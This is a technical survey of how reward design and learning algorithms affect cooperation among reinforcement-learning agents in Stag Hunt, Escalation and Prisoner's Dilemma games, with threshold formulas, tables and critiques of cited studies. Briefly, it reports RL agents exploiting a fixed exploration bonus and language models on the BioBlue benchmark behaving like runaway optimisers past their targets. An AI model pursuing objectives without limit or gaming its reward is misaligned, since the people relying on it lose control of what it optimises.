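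The researchers found the same smooth pattern in a version of the video game Pong, so it does not depend on the grid. Both agents earned 1 point whenever either hit the ball. If one agent missed, the game ended and the other lost an amount proportional to the number of hits so far. The agents learned from the screen image over 380,000 games. The researchers brightened a patch of the screen as the number of hits rose, so that the agents could see how large the penalty had become.

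Tang and colleagues applied reward randomization to Escalation. They described the game with two weights, one for each joint step (1 in the original game) and one that multiplies the streak length when an agent is left alone (−0.9 in the original game). Different weights led to equilibria with different streak lengths. When the second weight was set to 0, which removes the penalty, and the first stayed at 1, the agents learned the strategy that earns the most in the original game. They needed no further training in the original game.

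Without a penalty, agents need no trust to extend a streak of any length, so they can practise long streaks while they are still unreliable. The penalty matters less once they rarely make mistakes. At $k = 0.9$, a streak of 50 is worth extending only if the partner errs less than about 2.2% of the time. Agents that learn with the penalty in place have to become this reliable while their early mistakes make them more likely to leave.

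Nesterov-Rappoport trained one pair of deep Q-networks on a low-risk version for 20,000 episodes of 100 turns each. The average reward barely improved for about 15,000 episodes, although the best episodes passed 30 points. The average then climbed to 50 over the last 5,000 episodes, with a best episode of about 90, so the run would have looked like a failure if he had stopped it at 14,000 episodes.

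He concludes that the agents had nearly solved the game. That seems too strong for an average reward of 50 over 100 turns. According to the thesis, its graphs show the reward of "one or both" players, so each agent may have earned only half of this. He also suggests that the agents play a game of chicken at the end of an episode to decide who takes the penalty. But an agent gains nothing by leaving and gives up a point, even on the last turn. Slips and the walk to the first square are simpler explanations for the missing points.

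The sudden improvement may be related to the hidden streak length. An agent that cannot see $L$ cannot directly plan to leave at a particular length, so its main choice is whether to follow the lit square at all. At $k = 0.5$, following it until the partner fails still earns half a point per joint step, however unreliable the partner is. If only the partner slips, following starts to lose points overall when $k$ passes 1. We might therefore expect cooperation to drop sharply at some multiplier for agents that cannot see the streak and decline gradually for agents that can, but one run at one setting cannot test this.

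The printed code also does not reset the streak between episodes, so an agent that reaches the lit square alone on the first turn receives a penalty based on the previous episode's streak.

### Changing how the penalty grows

For any penalty $f(L)$, the trust needed for the next step is $f(L)/(1+f(L))$. The table compares several penalties. If the partner errs 5% of the time, continuing no longer raises the expected reward once the penalty reaches 19 points, and the last column gives the streak length at which this happens.

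| Penalty at streak length L | Trust at L = 1 | Trust at L = 10 | Trust at L = 50 | Continuing stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9L | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 21 |
| 0.3L | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 63 |
| 0.9L, capped at 5 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.83 | never |
| 0.9√L | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 445 |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | never |

If the penalty is capped at $C$, the trust an agent needs in its partner never exceeds $C/(1+C)$, so an agent with a reliable enough partner can continue indefinitely. A cap below 1 makes continuing risk-dominant at every length. A learning algorithm that clips large rewards also imposes a cap. A fixed penalty of 5 and a growing penalty capped at 5 both require trust of at most $5/6$, but the fixed penalty requires that much from the first repeated step, when the agents are still learning to move together.

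The square-root penalty is concave, meaning each extra step adds less than the one before. It has no upper limit, so the trust needed still approaches 1, but at 10 steps the trust needed is well below what the capped penalty requires. The cap is better for very long streaks. With these numbers, the square-root penalty passes 5 at a streak of 31.

A shorter episode removes the riskiest steps and the points they would have earned, but it does not make the earlier steps safer and may discourage agents from taking them. If the partner will either leave at once or stay until the end, the trust needed at $L = 10$ is 0.18 in a 50-step episode and 0.47 in a 20-step one, because there is less future reward to gain. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a known last step gives players a reason to defect there, and then at the step before. Escalation does not have this problem, because joining a cooperative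 partner on the last step still earns a point.

A concave penalty grows more slowly as the streak gets longer, but a concave utility function applied to all rewards gives more weight to each additional loss and less to each additional gain. For example, the utility $1-e^{-x}$ of a reward $x$ never exceeds 1 but has no lower limit. Using it in Escalation with $k = 0.9$ raises the trust needed from 0.47 to 0.70 at $L = 1$, and from 0.90 to more than 0.999 at $L = 10$.

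### Objectives with a target level

Designers can also limit how much of something an agent seeks by giving it a homeostatic objective, which has a target level, as thirst does. The agent gains by moving towards the target and gains nothing, or loses, by going past it. An agent that already has enough has no reason to take extreme actions to get more. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposes a set of multi-agent grid worlds for testing such objectives.

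The payoffs suggest that such a target would single out one of Escalation's fifty equilibria. If each agent wanted ten joint steps and no more, an eleventh would earn nothing and put 9 points at risk, so both would have reason to leave after ten. But the target would not make the first ten steps safer, and the tenth would still require trust of 0.89.

On the stag board, a target could remove the reason to cooperate. Suppose each agent's target is 20 points per episode, and it can collect them all from plants. Hunting together, foraging beside a hunter and foraging together then have the same value, so $R = T = P$. Hunting alone still loses points, so an agent that hunts risks a loss for no gain. To preserve the reason to cooperate, the target would have to be higher than an agent can reach by foraging.

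Metoyer's experiments give an example of a bounded objective, though with one agent at a time. The agent has three needs, which grow at every step and fall when the agent sees something new, picks up an object or opens a door. The sum of their squares is the agent's drive, and the bonus at each step is the amount by which the drive falls. As with potential-based bonuses, the intermediate terms cancel when the bonuses are added up, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. The total over an episode therefore can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75.

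This limit meant that agents could not gain from endless repetition, but it did not ensure that they learned to avoid it. With the algorithm settings that led all 20 agents to exploit the fixed bonus, none of 100 agents exploited the homeostatic bonus in the same task. But under another setting, which rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience, nine of ten agents with fast-growing needs kept picking up the key, even though their total bonus was negative, between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode.

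Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 agents learned the task with it, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The trained agents' moves stayed close to random, and they earned a discounted return of about 0.7, nearly all of it from keeping their needs low. On every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could press reset once or twice, still solve the task and earn at least 1.46, so the rewards did not favour giving up.

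A small penalty for the reset action solved the problem. At one rate of need growth, 1 of 20 agents learned the task with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

Language models can also have trouble with limited objectives. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested them on benchmarks modelled on biological and economic needs and reported systematic failures that resemble the behaviour of a runaway optimiser.

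## How learning algorithms treat reward size, clipping and risk

Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the cooperation threshold $p^*$ unchanged, and an idealised gradient learner follows the same path ten times faster. Real learners can respond differently because most algorithms contain some quantity of fixed size, such as a learning rate, an exploration bonus or a limit on rewards. Larger payoffs change the size of the game's rewards relative to that quantity. Demir and colleagues saw a hint of this when agents whose apples were worth less zapped others more.

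In the simplest case, larger rewards act like a higher learning rate. For example, consider a REINFORCE learner that keeps one softmax score for hunting and one for foraging, hunts half the time, and has a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline to compare rewards against. One failed hunt that pays −5 lowers its probability of hunting from 50% to 38%. If all rewards are ten times larger, the same failure pays −50 and lowers the probability to less than 1%, so the agent may hardly ever hunt again. Dividing the learning rate by ten would restore the original behaviour. PPO and the Adam optimiser both reduce this sensitivity to reward size. PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

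Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change how some learners behave. If a tabular Q-learner starts all its estimates at zero and explores in a fixed share of rounds, this scaling multiplies every estimate by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. Scaling does matter if the agent chooses by softmax, as Matignon and colleagues' agents did. Multiplying the rewards by ten then has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten.

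### Exploration bonuses

Many policy-gradient programs add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. If player 1 cooperates with probability $\theta_1$, its entropy is

$$H(\theta_1) = -\theta_1\ln\theta_1 - (1-\theta_1)\ln(1-\theta_1),$$

which is highest when $\theta_1$ is one half. The program multiplies the entropy by a weight $\tau$ and adds it to the expected payoff. With $K = (R-T)+(P-S)$ as before, the gradient becomes

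$$K(\theta_2 - p^*) + \tau \ln\frac{1-\theta_1}{\theta_1}.$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $\theta_1$ gives

$$\theta_1 = \sigma\!\left(\frac{K(\theta_2-p^*)}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If both players behave alike, learning can come to rest only where

$$\theta = \sigma\!\left(\frac{K(\theta-p^*)}{\tau}\right).$$

Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies $K$ by ten and does not change $p^*$, so it has the same effect as dividing the entropy weight by ten.

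In the game with $R=4$, $S=-5$, $T=3$ and $P=1$, where $K=7$ and $p^*=0.857$, the equation has a single solution at $\tau=1$, about 0.0025, so the pair almost always defects. Mutual cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium of the game, but these learners cannot sustain it. Against a partner who always cooperates, cooperating earns only one point more than defecting, so an agent with this entropy weight would cooperate just 73% of the time. Because that is below the 85.7% threshold, the partner has reason to cooperate less, and cooperation keeps falling.

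With all rewards ten times larger, cooperating with a reliable partner earns ten points more than defecting, and the agent cooperates with such a partner more than 99.99% of the time. The equation now has three solutions: one near 0, one near 1 and an unstable one at 0.887 that separates them. The cooperative solution first appears when the rewards are about 4.4 times their original size or, with the original rewards, when $\tau$ falls below about 0.23.

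Larger rewards therefore help a cooperating pair keep cooperating, but they do not help a new pair start. Two untrained agents that each cooperate half the time begin well below 0.887 and learn to defect at either reward size.

Very small rewards can also make nearly random choices look like partial cooperation. When the original rewards are divided by ten, the only solution is 0.42, because the bonus outweighs the game's rewards and the agents choose nearly at random.

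An entropy bonus can also remove the worse equilibrium. On the stag board with a penalty of 1, the single-encounter payoffs give $p^*=1/3$ and $K=6$. With $\tau=1$, the only solution is a hunting probability of 0.98, so two foragers would come to hunt together. A strong bonus favours the risk-dominant equilibrium because it pulls both players' probabilities towards one half, and each player then makes the better reply to a nearly random partner.

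The slope of $\sigma$ never exceeds one quarter, so the equation has exactly one solution when $\tau$ is greater than $K/4$. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* treats a unique solution as an advantage. Its agents combine an entropy term with risk aversion, and the paper proves that a small error in their estimated payoffs then changes their policies only slightly, whereas a Nash equilibrium can switch from one strategy to another. In a Stag Hunt with a threshold above one half, however, players at the unique solution produced by a large entropy weight always defect more often than they cooperate.

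### Normalising rewards

Programs often rescale rewards automatically to avoid these problems. One method divides each reward by a running estimate of how much returns vary. Another, common in PPO, rescales advantages, which measure how much better each action did than expected. It subtracts the batch's average advantage from each one and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation.

If the program normalises rewards, multiplying them all by ten should have little effect, because the normaliser divides the ten out. But the entropy weight is then relative to the normalised rewards, so its strength depends on how widely the raw rewards vary.

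This matters when $S$ is very low. Suppose $R=4$, $T=3$, $P=1$ and $S=-100$, and both players cooperate half the time. The standard deviation of the four payoffs is about 44, so division shrinks the one-point gain from joining a cooperator instead of exploiting it to about 0.02. An entropy weight that was negligible relative to the original gain may now be large relative to the scaled one. As failed hunts become rarer, the standard deviation falls and the scaled gain grows again, so a fixed entropy weight acts like one that changes during training.

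Subtracting an average from rewards can also alter the game. In a one-step game, subtracting the same number from every payoff doesn't change the agents' incentives. But if an episode ends when the agents receive their rewards, subtracting a positive number at every step penalises long episodes. This gives agents a new reason to forage if hunting together takes more steps than reaching a plant. Dividing the rewards without subtracting an average avoids this problem.

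### Clipping rewards

Clipping replaces any reward outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. Unlike division, it changes some payoffs but not others, so it can turn one game into another.

If a program clips $R=4$, $S=-5$, $T=3$ and $P=1$ to the range from −1 to 1, then $R$, $T$ and $P$ all become 1 and $S$ becomes −1. Mutual cooperation then gives the same reward as mutual defection, and cooperating alone still gives a negative reward. The threshold rises to 1, so cooperating is never better than defecting, and is equally good only if the partner is certain to cooperate. On the stag board, clipping to the same range reduces the reward for a joint capture from 5 to 1, the same as the reward for a single plant.

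In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2013) set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that they could use the same learning settings across games with very different scores. They noted that their agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. This matters in a Stag Hunt, where the only reason to cooperate is that catching a stag together gives a larger reward than catching a hare alone.

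A wider clipping range can make cooperation easier to learn. Clipping $S=-100$ to −5 while leaving the other payoffs unchanged lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.86. Under direct gradient ascent, about one random start in 25 then leads to cooperation, up from one in 5,200 without clipping.

Clipping the loss from a failed hunt harms the agents if that loss is real. Suppose the partner cooperates 90% of the time. With clipped rewards, cooperating averages 3.1 and defecting averages 2.8, so the agent cooperates. With the original rewards, cooperating averages −6.4. Clipping is safe here only if the partner soon becomes reliable enough that failed hunts almost never happen.

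### Clipping errors

Many deep Q-networks limit errors instead of rewards. The error is the gap between an agent's estimate and the result it has just seen. With the Huber loss, a common choice, any error larger than 1 changes the estimate only as strongly as an error of 1. This prevents sudden jumps in the estimate, but it also means that a very bad result changes the estimate hardly more than a moderately bad one.

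In the same game with $S=-5$ and a partner who cooperates 70% of the time, cooperating averages 1.3 and defecting 2.4, so an agent that learned the true averages would defect. If errors are limited to 1 in either direction, the estimates settle where the upward and downward updates balance, at about 3.6 for cooperating and 2.6 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

In this game, the limit moves the effective threshold from 0.857 to 0.5. The threshold would still be 0.5 if $S$ were −100, because the learner responds to how often a hunt fails and largely ignores the size of each loss. Dividing all the rewards by ten brings every error below 1, and the threshold returns to 0.857. Rescaling the rewards can therefore reverse an agent's preference, even though it should have no effect. This calculation covers a one-step game with a partner whose behavior doesn't change, and the effect may be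 less clear-cut for a neural network that estimates returns over many steps.

### Clipping value estimates

PPO agents also learn to predict the return from each state, and they use this value estimate to judge whether an action did better than expected. Value clipping limits how training changes the estimate. Some programs restrict how far it can move in one update. Recent versions of RLlib, a widely used training library, instead cap the squared error, so an example whose error exceeds the cap contributes nothing to the update of the value estimate.

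Yasir and colleagues trained their stag hunters with RLlib and a value clip of 10, in a game where a joint capture was worth 25. If the clip capped the squared error, a plant (a squared error of 4) or meeting the stag alone (1) would change an untrained prediction of 0, but a joint capture (625) would not. Captures could affect the prediction only after it had risen to about 22 for some other reason.

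The effect of this on the policy is less clear. The policy update still compares the 25 points with a low prediction, so a capture would strongly encourage the moves that came before it. But a prediction that never rises as the agents close in on the stag cannot help show which of those moves mattered, so learning might be noisier. Agents in five of the eight versions learned to hunt at least some of the time, so the clip alone cannot explain the failures in the other three.

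Clipping may have contributed, but this has not been tested. One test would be to retrain the three failed versions with a much higher clip. Another would be to divide all the rewards by ten, which reduces the squared error for a capture to 6.25 and leaves the threshold unchanged. The entropy weight would also have to be divided by ten, or the test would change two things at once.

### Games with the same threshold

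Two games can also have the same threshold but very different stakes. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck studied such games with human players in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001). In all three of their Stag Hunts, $p^*$ is 0.8, so a player should cooperate under the same beliefs. The last column shows how much a player loses by cooperating with a partner who cooperates 60% of the time.

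| Game | R | S | T | P | K | Loss from cooperating at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stakes | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Medium stakes | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Small stakes | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

The participants played repeatedly with changing partners. The larger the stakes, the more often they chose the better reply, and the more often play ended in mutual defection.

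The fixed-point equation predicts the same order if we treat $\tau$ as a measure of how prone people are to mistakes. With $\tau=10$, the solutions are 2%, 17% and 33% cooperation for large, medium and small stakes. On this account, people cooperate more when the stakes are small because they have less reason to avoid the worse reply. They need not trust each other more than they do when the stakes are large.

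Nesterov-Rappoport's simple Q-learners cooperated about 15% of the time in a "low risk" one-step game and never in a similar "high risk" game. Both games had $R=0.45$. The low-risk game had $T=0.43$ and $P=0.08$, and the high-risk game had $T=0.40$ and $P=0.20$.

He attributes the difference partly to cooperation's small basin of attraction in the high-risk game. But if a player who cooperates alone gets 0, both games have a threshold of 0.8, and cooperation's basin under direct gradient ascent is 8% in both. In that case, the high-risk game is Battalio and colleagues' medium-stakes game with every payoff divided by 100.

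The value of $S$ is uncertain because the thesis's payoff table omits it and the default in the printed code is −5. That default would give thresholds of 0.996 in the low-risk game and 0.990 in the high-risk one. The labels would then be reversed, and pairs would have cooperated more in the game with the higher threshold. Setting $S = 0$ fits the labels and results better, but only the settings of the original runs could confirm it.

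If $S$ was 0, errors in the agents' estimates could explain the result. The agents had a learning rate of 0.1, so their estimates depended heavily on the last few rounds. Against a random partner, defecting earns more on average than cooperating, by 0.03 in the low-risk game and 0.075 in the high-risk game. Rewards for defecting also vary more in the low-risk game, where they range from 0.08 to 0.43, than in the high-risk game, where they range from 0.20 to 0.40. Ignoring later rewards, we estimate that chance makes cooperation look better to an agent at a given moment about 32% of the time in the low-risk game and 9% in the high-risk game. It would look better to both agents at once about 10% of the time in the low-risk game and less than 1% in the high-risk game.

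This is only a rough explanation. The agents could see the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.9, so they may also have learned to respond to what their partner had just done.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) also links mistakes to cooperation. Its two agents play a repeated Stag Hunt without knowing the payoffs, and they reach mutual cooperation when they learn slowly and are prone to error. The effect of mistakes is consistent with the human experiment and the estimate above. Slow learning may help for a separate reason, because a slow learner does not give up on hunting stag after a few failures. But slow learning would also reduce the random swings that make cooperation look attractive in the Q-table calculation, so its benefit may depend on how the agents start.

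### When the level of payoffs matters

The results so far depend on differences between payoffs. The gap $R-P$ between mutual cooperation and mutual defection affects neither the threshold nor the gradient, but it can affect an agent that explores more when it is doing badly.

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, study players that each hold a belief about the others' strategies and usually play the better reply to it. From time to time, a player tests its belief against what the others have done and picks a new one at random if the belief does not match. A player whose belief passes still replaces it with probability $\xi^{f(U)}$, where $\xi$ is a small number, $U$ is the payoff the player expects and $f$ is an increasing function, so players explore less when they expect a higher payoff.

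Suppose $\xi=0.1$ and $f$ leaves payoffs of 1 and 4 unchanged. In the Stag Hunt with $R=4$ and $P=1$, a player whose belief is correct abandons it with probability 0.1 under mutual defection and 0.0001 under mutual cooperation, so the pair is far more likely to leave defection than cooperation. Yang and Wu prove that as exploration becomes rare, such players spend nearly all their time at the approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player the highest payoff. Here that is mutual cooperation, however low $S$ is.

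Subtracting 4 from both $R$ and $T$ reverses the outcome for these players, because mutual cooperation then gives 0 and mutual defection still gives 1, but it has no effect on a gradient learner. If the players have different functions $f$, the result can also favour the one who is hardest to satisfy. The proof applies to games without a board, in which players can observe one another's actions for long periods between changes of belief. It describes the very long run, not how quickly a pair would start cooperating.

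### Learning more from good news than from bad

Another way to help agents cooperate is to make them learn less from bad results. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses a normal learning rate when a result is better than expected and a smaller one when it is worse. Lenient learners ignore many low rewards early in training and fewer as they gain experience. The rationale for both methods is that a partner's early mistakes are weak evidence of how well an action will work once the partner has learned.

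We can work out what hysteresis does to the threshold. Suppose the agent learns from bad news at $\kappa$ times the rate it learns from good news, where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. If the partner cooperates with probability $q$, the estimate for cooperating, $m$, settles where the two kinds of update balance:

$$q(R-m) = \kappa(1-q)(m-S).$$

The same reasoning gives the estimate for defecting, with $T$ in place of $R$ and $P$ in place of $S$. Provided that $T$ is at least as large as $P$, the estimates are equal when $q$ is

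$$p^*_\kappa = \frac{\kappa(P-S)}{(R-T)+\kappa(P-S)}.$$

This is the usual threshold with fear multiplied by $\kappa$. In the game with $S=-5$, an agent that learns a tenth as fast from worse-than-expected rewards as from better-than-expected ones ($\kappa=0.1$) has a threshold of 0.375 instead of 0.857. Cooperation is risk-dominant when $\kappa$ is below $(R-T)/(P-S)$, which is about 0.01 at $S=-100$.

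Forgiveness lowers a hysteretic agent's reward if its partner never improves. With a partner who cooperates 40% of the time, the agent keeps cooperating and averages −1.4, while defecting would earn 1.8.

### Risk-averse and risk-seeking learners

Forgiving learners overestimate uncertain actions as a side effect of their update rule, whereas risk-sensitive learners have an attitude to uncertainty built into their objective. For learners that use the entropic risk measure, Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when $S$ is below $T$ and $P$ below $R$, as in the Stag Hunts here, the threshold falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $\beta$ rises from strongly negative (risk-averse) to strongly positive (risk-seeking). A designer who can set $\beta$ can therefore obtain any threshold without changing the rewards.

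A little risk-seeking can offset a large penalty. In the game with $S=-5$, cooperation becomes risk-dominant when $\beta$ reaches about 0.36. A $\beta$ of 0.39 is enough however low $S$ is, because $S$ enters the formula only as $e^{\beta S}$, which cannot fall below zero.

Mohammadi and colleagues also identify games in which risk attitude makes no difference. In these games, one equilibrium gives every player at least as high a payoff as the other, and its action also has the better worst case. Stag Hunt is not one of them, because hunting has the higher payoff but foraging has the better worst case.

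Reward size strongly affects entropic learners because their formula multiplies every payoff by $\beta$. Making rewards ten times larger therefore has the same effect as making $\beta$ ten times larger. In the standard Stag Hunt ($R=4$, $S=0$, $T=3$, $P=1$), a slightly risk-averse learner with $\beta=-0.1$ has a threshold of 0.57. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises it to 0.95.

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about risk aversion with a different measure. Its risk-averse agent plays a Stag Hunt with $T=P$ and subtracts $\beta$ times the standard deviation of its reward from the average. Defection gives the same reward whatever the partner does, so the penalty lowers only the value of cooperation. Making agents cautious is a common way to protect them from unpredictable partners, but here it means they need more trust before they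 cooperate.

Solving the condition under which the two actions are equally good gives a new threshold of roughly

$$p^* + \beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)}.$$

On the stag board with a penalty of 1, a $\beta$ of 0.2 raises the threshold from 0.33 to about 0.43. The formula printed by Ganguly and colleagues also divides the second term by $R-S$, which would make the effect of caution shrink as rewards grow. That division does not follow from their starting condition, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rewards and their size cancels out. The error does not change the direction of their result.

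A third kind of caution comes from prospect theory, a model of how people judge gains and losses. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) use it to simulate people and pair these simulated people with ordinary reward-maximising learners in classic two-by-two games. The model treats each outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. With the paper's typical parameter values, a gain of $x$ counts as $x^{0.88}$ and a loss of the same size as $-2.25x^{0.88}$.

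If the reference point is 0, this raises the threshold in the game with $S=-5$ from 0.857 to 0.93. But if the agent has grown used to mutual cooperation and its reference point is $R=4$, any lower reward counts as a loss, including the 3 points from exploiting a partner, and the threshold falls to 0.81. Waldner and colleagues also model the tendency to give rare events too much weight, which makes cooperation harder. A one-in-seven chance of being left alone, the most an ordinary player would accept in this game, is weighted as if it were about 21%.

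The next table shows how often a steady partner must cooperate before each of these learners prefers to cooperate too in the game with $R=4$, $S=-5$, $T=3$ and $P=1$.

| Learner | Rewards divided by 10 | Original rewards | Rewards multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Errors limited to 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hysteretic, κ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Entropic, risk-seeking, β = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
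| Entropic, risk-averse, β = −0.1 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.9998 |
| Average minus 0.2 standard deviations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Loss-averse, reference point 0 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

### Does caution or optimism work better?

The thresholds fit the results of experiments on nine-by-nine boards and cooperative benchmarks, where strong risk aversion made agents avoid the stag and risk-seeking helped them coordinate.

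Researchers disagree about whether risk aversion makes agents more robust. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* reports that its agents did much better than Nash-based ones when paired with partners they had not trained with. Ganguly and colleagues argue that caution about rewards makes cooperation more fragile. Both can be right, because the first claim is about agents' own scores and the second is about cooperation. For example, an agent that forages gets much the same reward with any partner, so its score is robust even though it never cooperates.

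Ganguly and colleagues argue that optimistic and hysteretic learners are good at discovering cooperation but lose it when their partners keep behaving unpredictably. Ordinary learners have this problem too. At a threshold of 0.857, cooperation stops being worthwhile if an otherwise cooperative partner picks its action at random in more than about 29% of rounds.

The hysteretic formula suggests the opposite for learners whose forgiveness is permanent. With $\kappa=0.1$, cooperation remains attractive until the partner defects more than 62% of the time. The argument fits lenient learners better because their forgiveness fades. As it fades, the rate of partner cooperation they require rises back towards 0.857, and a partner that still explores too much can then drive them to defect.

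Ganguly and colleagues propose keeping the original rewards and adjusting how fast the agent learns. Their agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner cooperates and multiplies each policy update by

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

The factor is smallest when the partner cooperates half the time, because the partner is then hardest to predict. An agent therefore learns slowly with an erratic partner and at nearly full speed with a consistent one. In the researchers' repeated Stag Hunt, the method kept cooperation near 100% under heavy partner noise that made ordinary and prosocial learners stop cooperating. It failed when partners changed their behaviour very rapidly, so the researchers let $\beta$ adapt during training.

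They also say that the method lowers the cooperation threshold. Multiplying a whole update by a positive number cannot do that against a steady partner, because it never changes the update's direction. But when both players are learning, it can enlarge the set of starting points that lead to cooperation. Suppose the threshold is 0.857, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 70% of the time. Under ordinary gradient ascent, both end up defecting because their cooperation probabilities add up to 1.7, just below the required 1.714. With $\beta=10$ and accurate estimates, the first player learns slowly because its partner is erratic, while the second learns quickly because its partner is reliable. The second player's cooperation probability rises above the threshold before the first player's falls to it, and both learn to cooperate. If both players start below the threshold, the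 factor only slows their move towards defection.

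## Fines and punishment for defectors

A designer can also take reward away from agents that defect, without changing the learning algorithm. The hardest test is the standard Prisoner's Dilemma ($R=3$, $S=0$, $T=4$, $P=1$), where fear and greed both equal 1. The effect of a fine of size $d$ depends on which defections trigger it.

| What triggers the fine | R | S | T | P | Fear | Greed | Game once d exceeds 1 |
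|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any defection | 3 | 0 | 4 − d | 1 − d | 1 − d | 1 − d | cooperation always better |
| Defecting against a cooperator | 3 | 0 | 4 − d | 1 | 1 | 1 − d | Stag Hunt |
| Defecting against a defector | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 − d | 1 − d | 1 | Chicken |
| Defecting against a cooperator, who receives the fine | 3 | d | 4 − d | 1 | 1 − d | 1 − d | cooperation always better |

A fine of $d$ on every defection reduces both fear and greed by $d$. Once $d$ exceeds 1, cooperation earns a higher reward than defection whatever the partner does, and a gradient learner moves towards cooperation from any starting point.

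A fine on exploiting a cooperator reduces greed but not fear. The cooperation threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1-(1-d)} = \frac{1}{d}.$$

A fine of 2 for exploiting a cooperator gives a threshold of 0.5, and cooperation's basin of attraction under direct gradient ascent then covers 50% of the starting points. A fine of 4 lowers the threshold to 0.25 and expands the basin to 87.5%. Even a fine of 100 leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium, because two agents that have already settled on defecting never exploit a cooperator, so they never incur the fine and have no reason to change. A fine of 1.5 on every defection removes that equilibrium.

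In the last row, the fine has the same narrow trigger but goes to the victim. This transfer reduces fear as well as greed, because cooperating alone now earns $d$. It affects the players' choices in the same way as a fine on every defection, but destroys no reward.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LMFPPO-UBP*, trained agents with a fine similar to the one in the second row. Each agent on a 200×200 lattice plays five overlapping public goods games with its neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 point to each game, and the pot is multiplied by $r$ and split among five players. Defecting in all five games saves an agent 5 points but loses it $r$, for a net gain of $5-r$ before the fine. A defector is fined 0.5 points for each of its four neighbours that cooperates. At $r=4$ the gain from defecting is 1, so in a single round cooperation is strictly better only for an agent with at least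 three cooperating neighbours. An agent whose neighbours all defect is not fined for defecting. Yang and colleagues report stable cooperation at low multipliers, where ordinary Q-learning and an imitation-based rule did worse.

When fear and greed differ, increasing a fine on every defection cancels the smaller one first. While the fine lies between the two, the game is a Stag Hunt if fear is larger and Chicken if greed is larger. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes sanctions that grow with an agent's record of past violations and says that they turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination game. That is true only while the sanction is larger than greed and smaller than fear. As the record grows, the sanction exceeds both, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. In the game above, a sanction of 0.3 per recorded violation passes 1 at the fourth violation.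 Two untrained agents that defect half the time would each reach that point in about eight rounds.

All this assumes perfect detection. If the rule catches a share $q$ of defections and wrongly fines a share $f$ of cooperative acts, a fine of $d$ deters defection only if $(q-f)d$ exceeds 1. A detector that catches 60% of defections and wrongly fines 20% of cooperative acts needs a fine above 2.5. At that size, wrongful fines reduce each cooperator's reward by an average of half a point per encounter.

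Agents can also fail to learn to cooperate when a fine makes cooperation the better choice in every single round. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, trained pairs of Q-learners that remember the previous round, with $R=3$, $S=1$, $T=2$ and $P=0$. Fear and greed are both −1, as in the game above with a fine of 2 on every defection. When exploration started at 2%, both agents learned to cooperate unconditionally in 823 of 1,000 runs. In another 64, they learned to cooperate only if both had made the same choice in the previous round. With such a partner, defecting after a mismatch earns more reward overall, because one round of mutual defection restores cooperation. In 13 runs, they learned to cooperate only after mutual defection, so they alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When exploration started at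 100%, all 1,000 pairs learned unconditional cooperation.

### When the agents do the punishing

In many grid worlds no referee imposes fines, but agents can pay to punish each other. Suppose every cooperator punishes any defector it meets, at a cost of $c$ to itself and $d$ to the defector, and defectors punish nobody. Then $S=-c$ and $T=4-d$, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{1+c}{d+c}.$$

With a fine of 4, the threshold is 0.25 if the punisher loses no reward, 0.4 if it loses 1 and 0.625 if it loses 4. The fine reduces greed, but the punisher's loss increases fear, because a cooperator among defectors now also loses reward by punishing them.

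The formula also assumes that cooperators will punish. A cooperator that never punishes avoids losing $c$ each time it meets a defector, and loses nothing against cooperators. This is the second-order free-rider problem, which *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) defines as cooperating while leaving the punishing to others. For example, if deterring one defector gives each of five agents 2 points and the punisher gives up 3, the group gains 7 points in total. But the punisher loses 1 point, when it would have gained 2 if another agent had punished. Groups can also contribute to a common fund for punishment, but *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that on a lattice such a fund lasts only if it also punishes cooperators who do not contribute.

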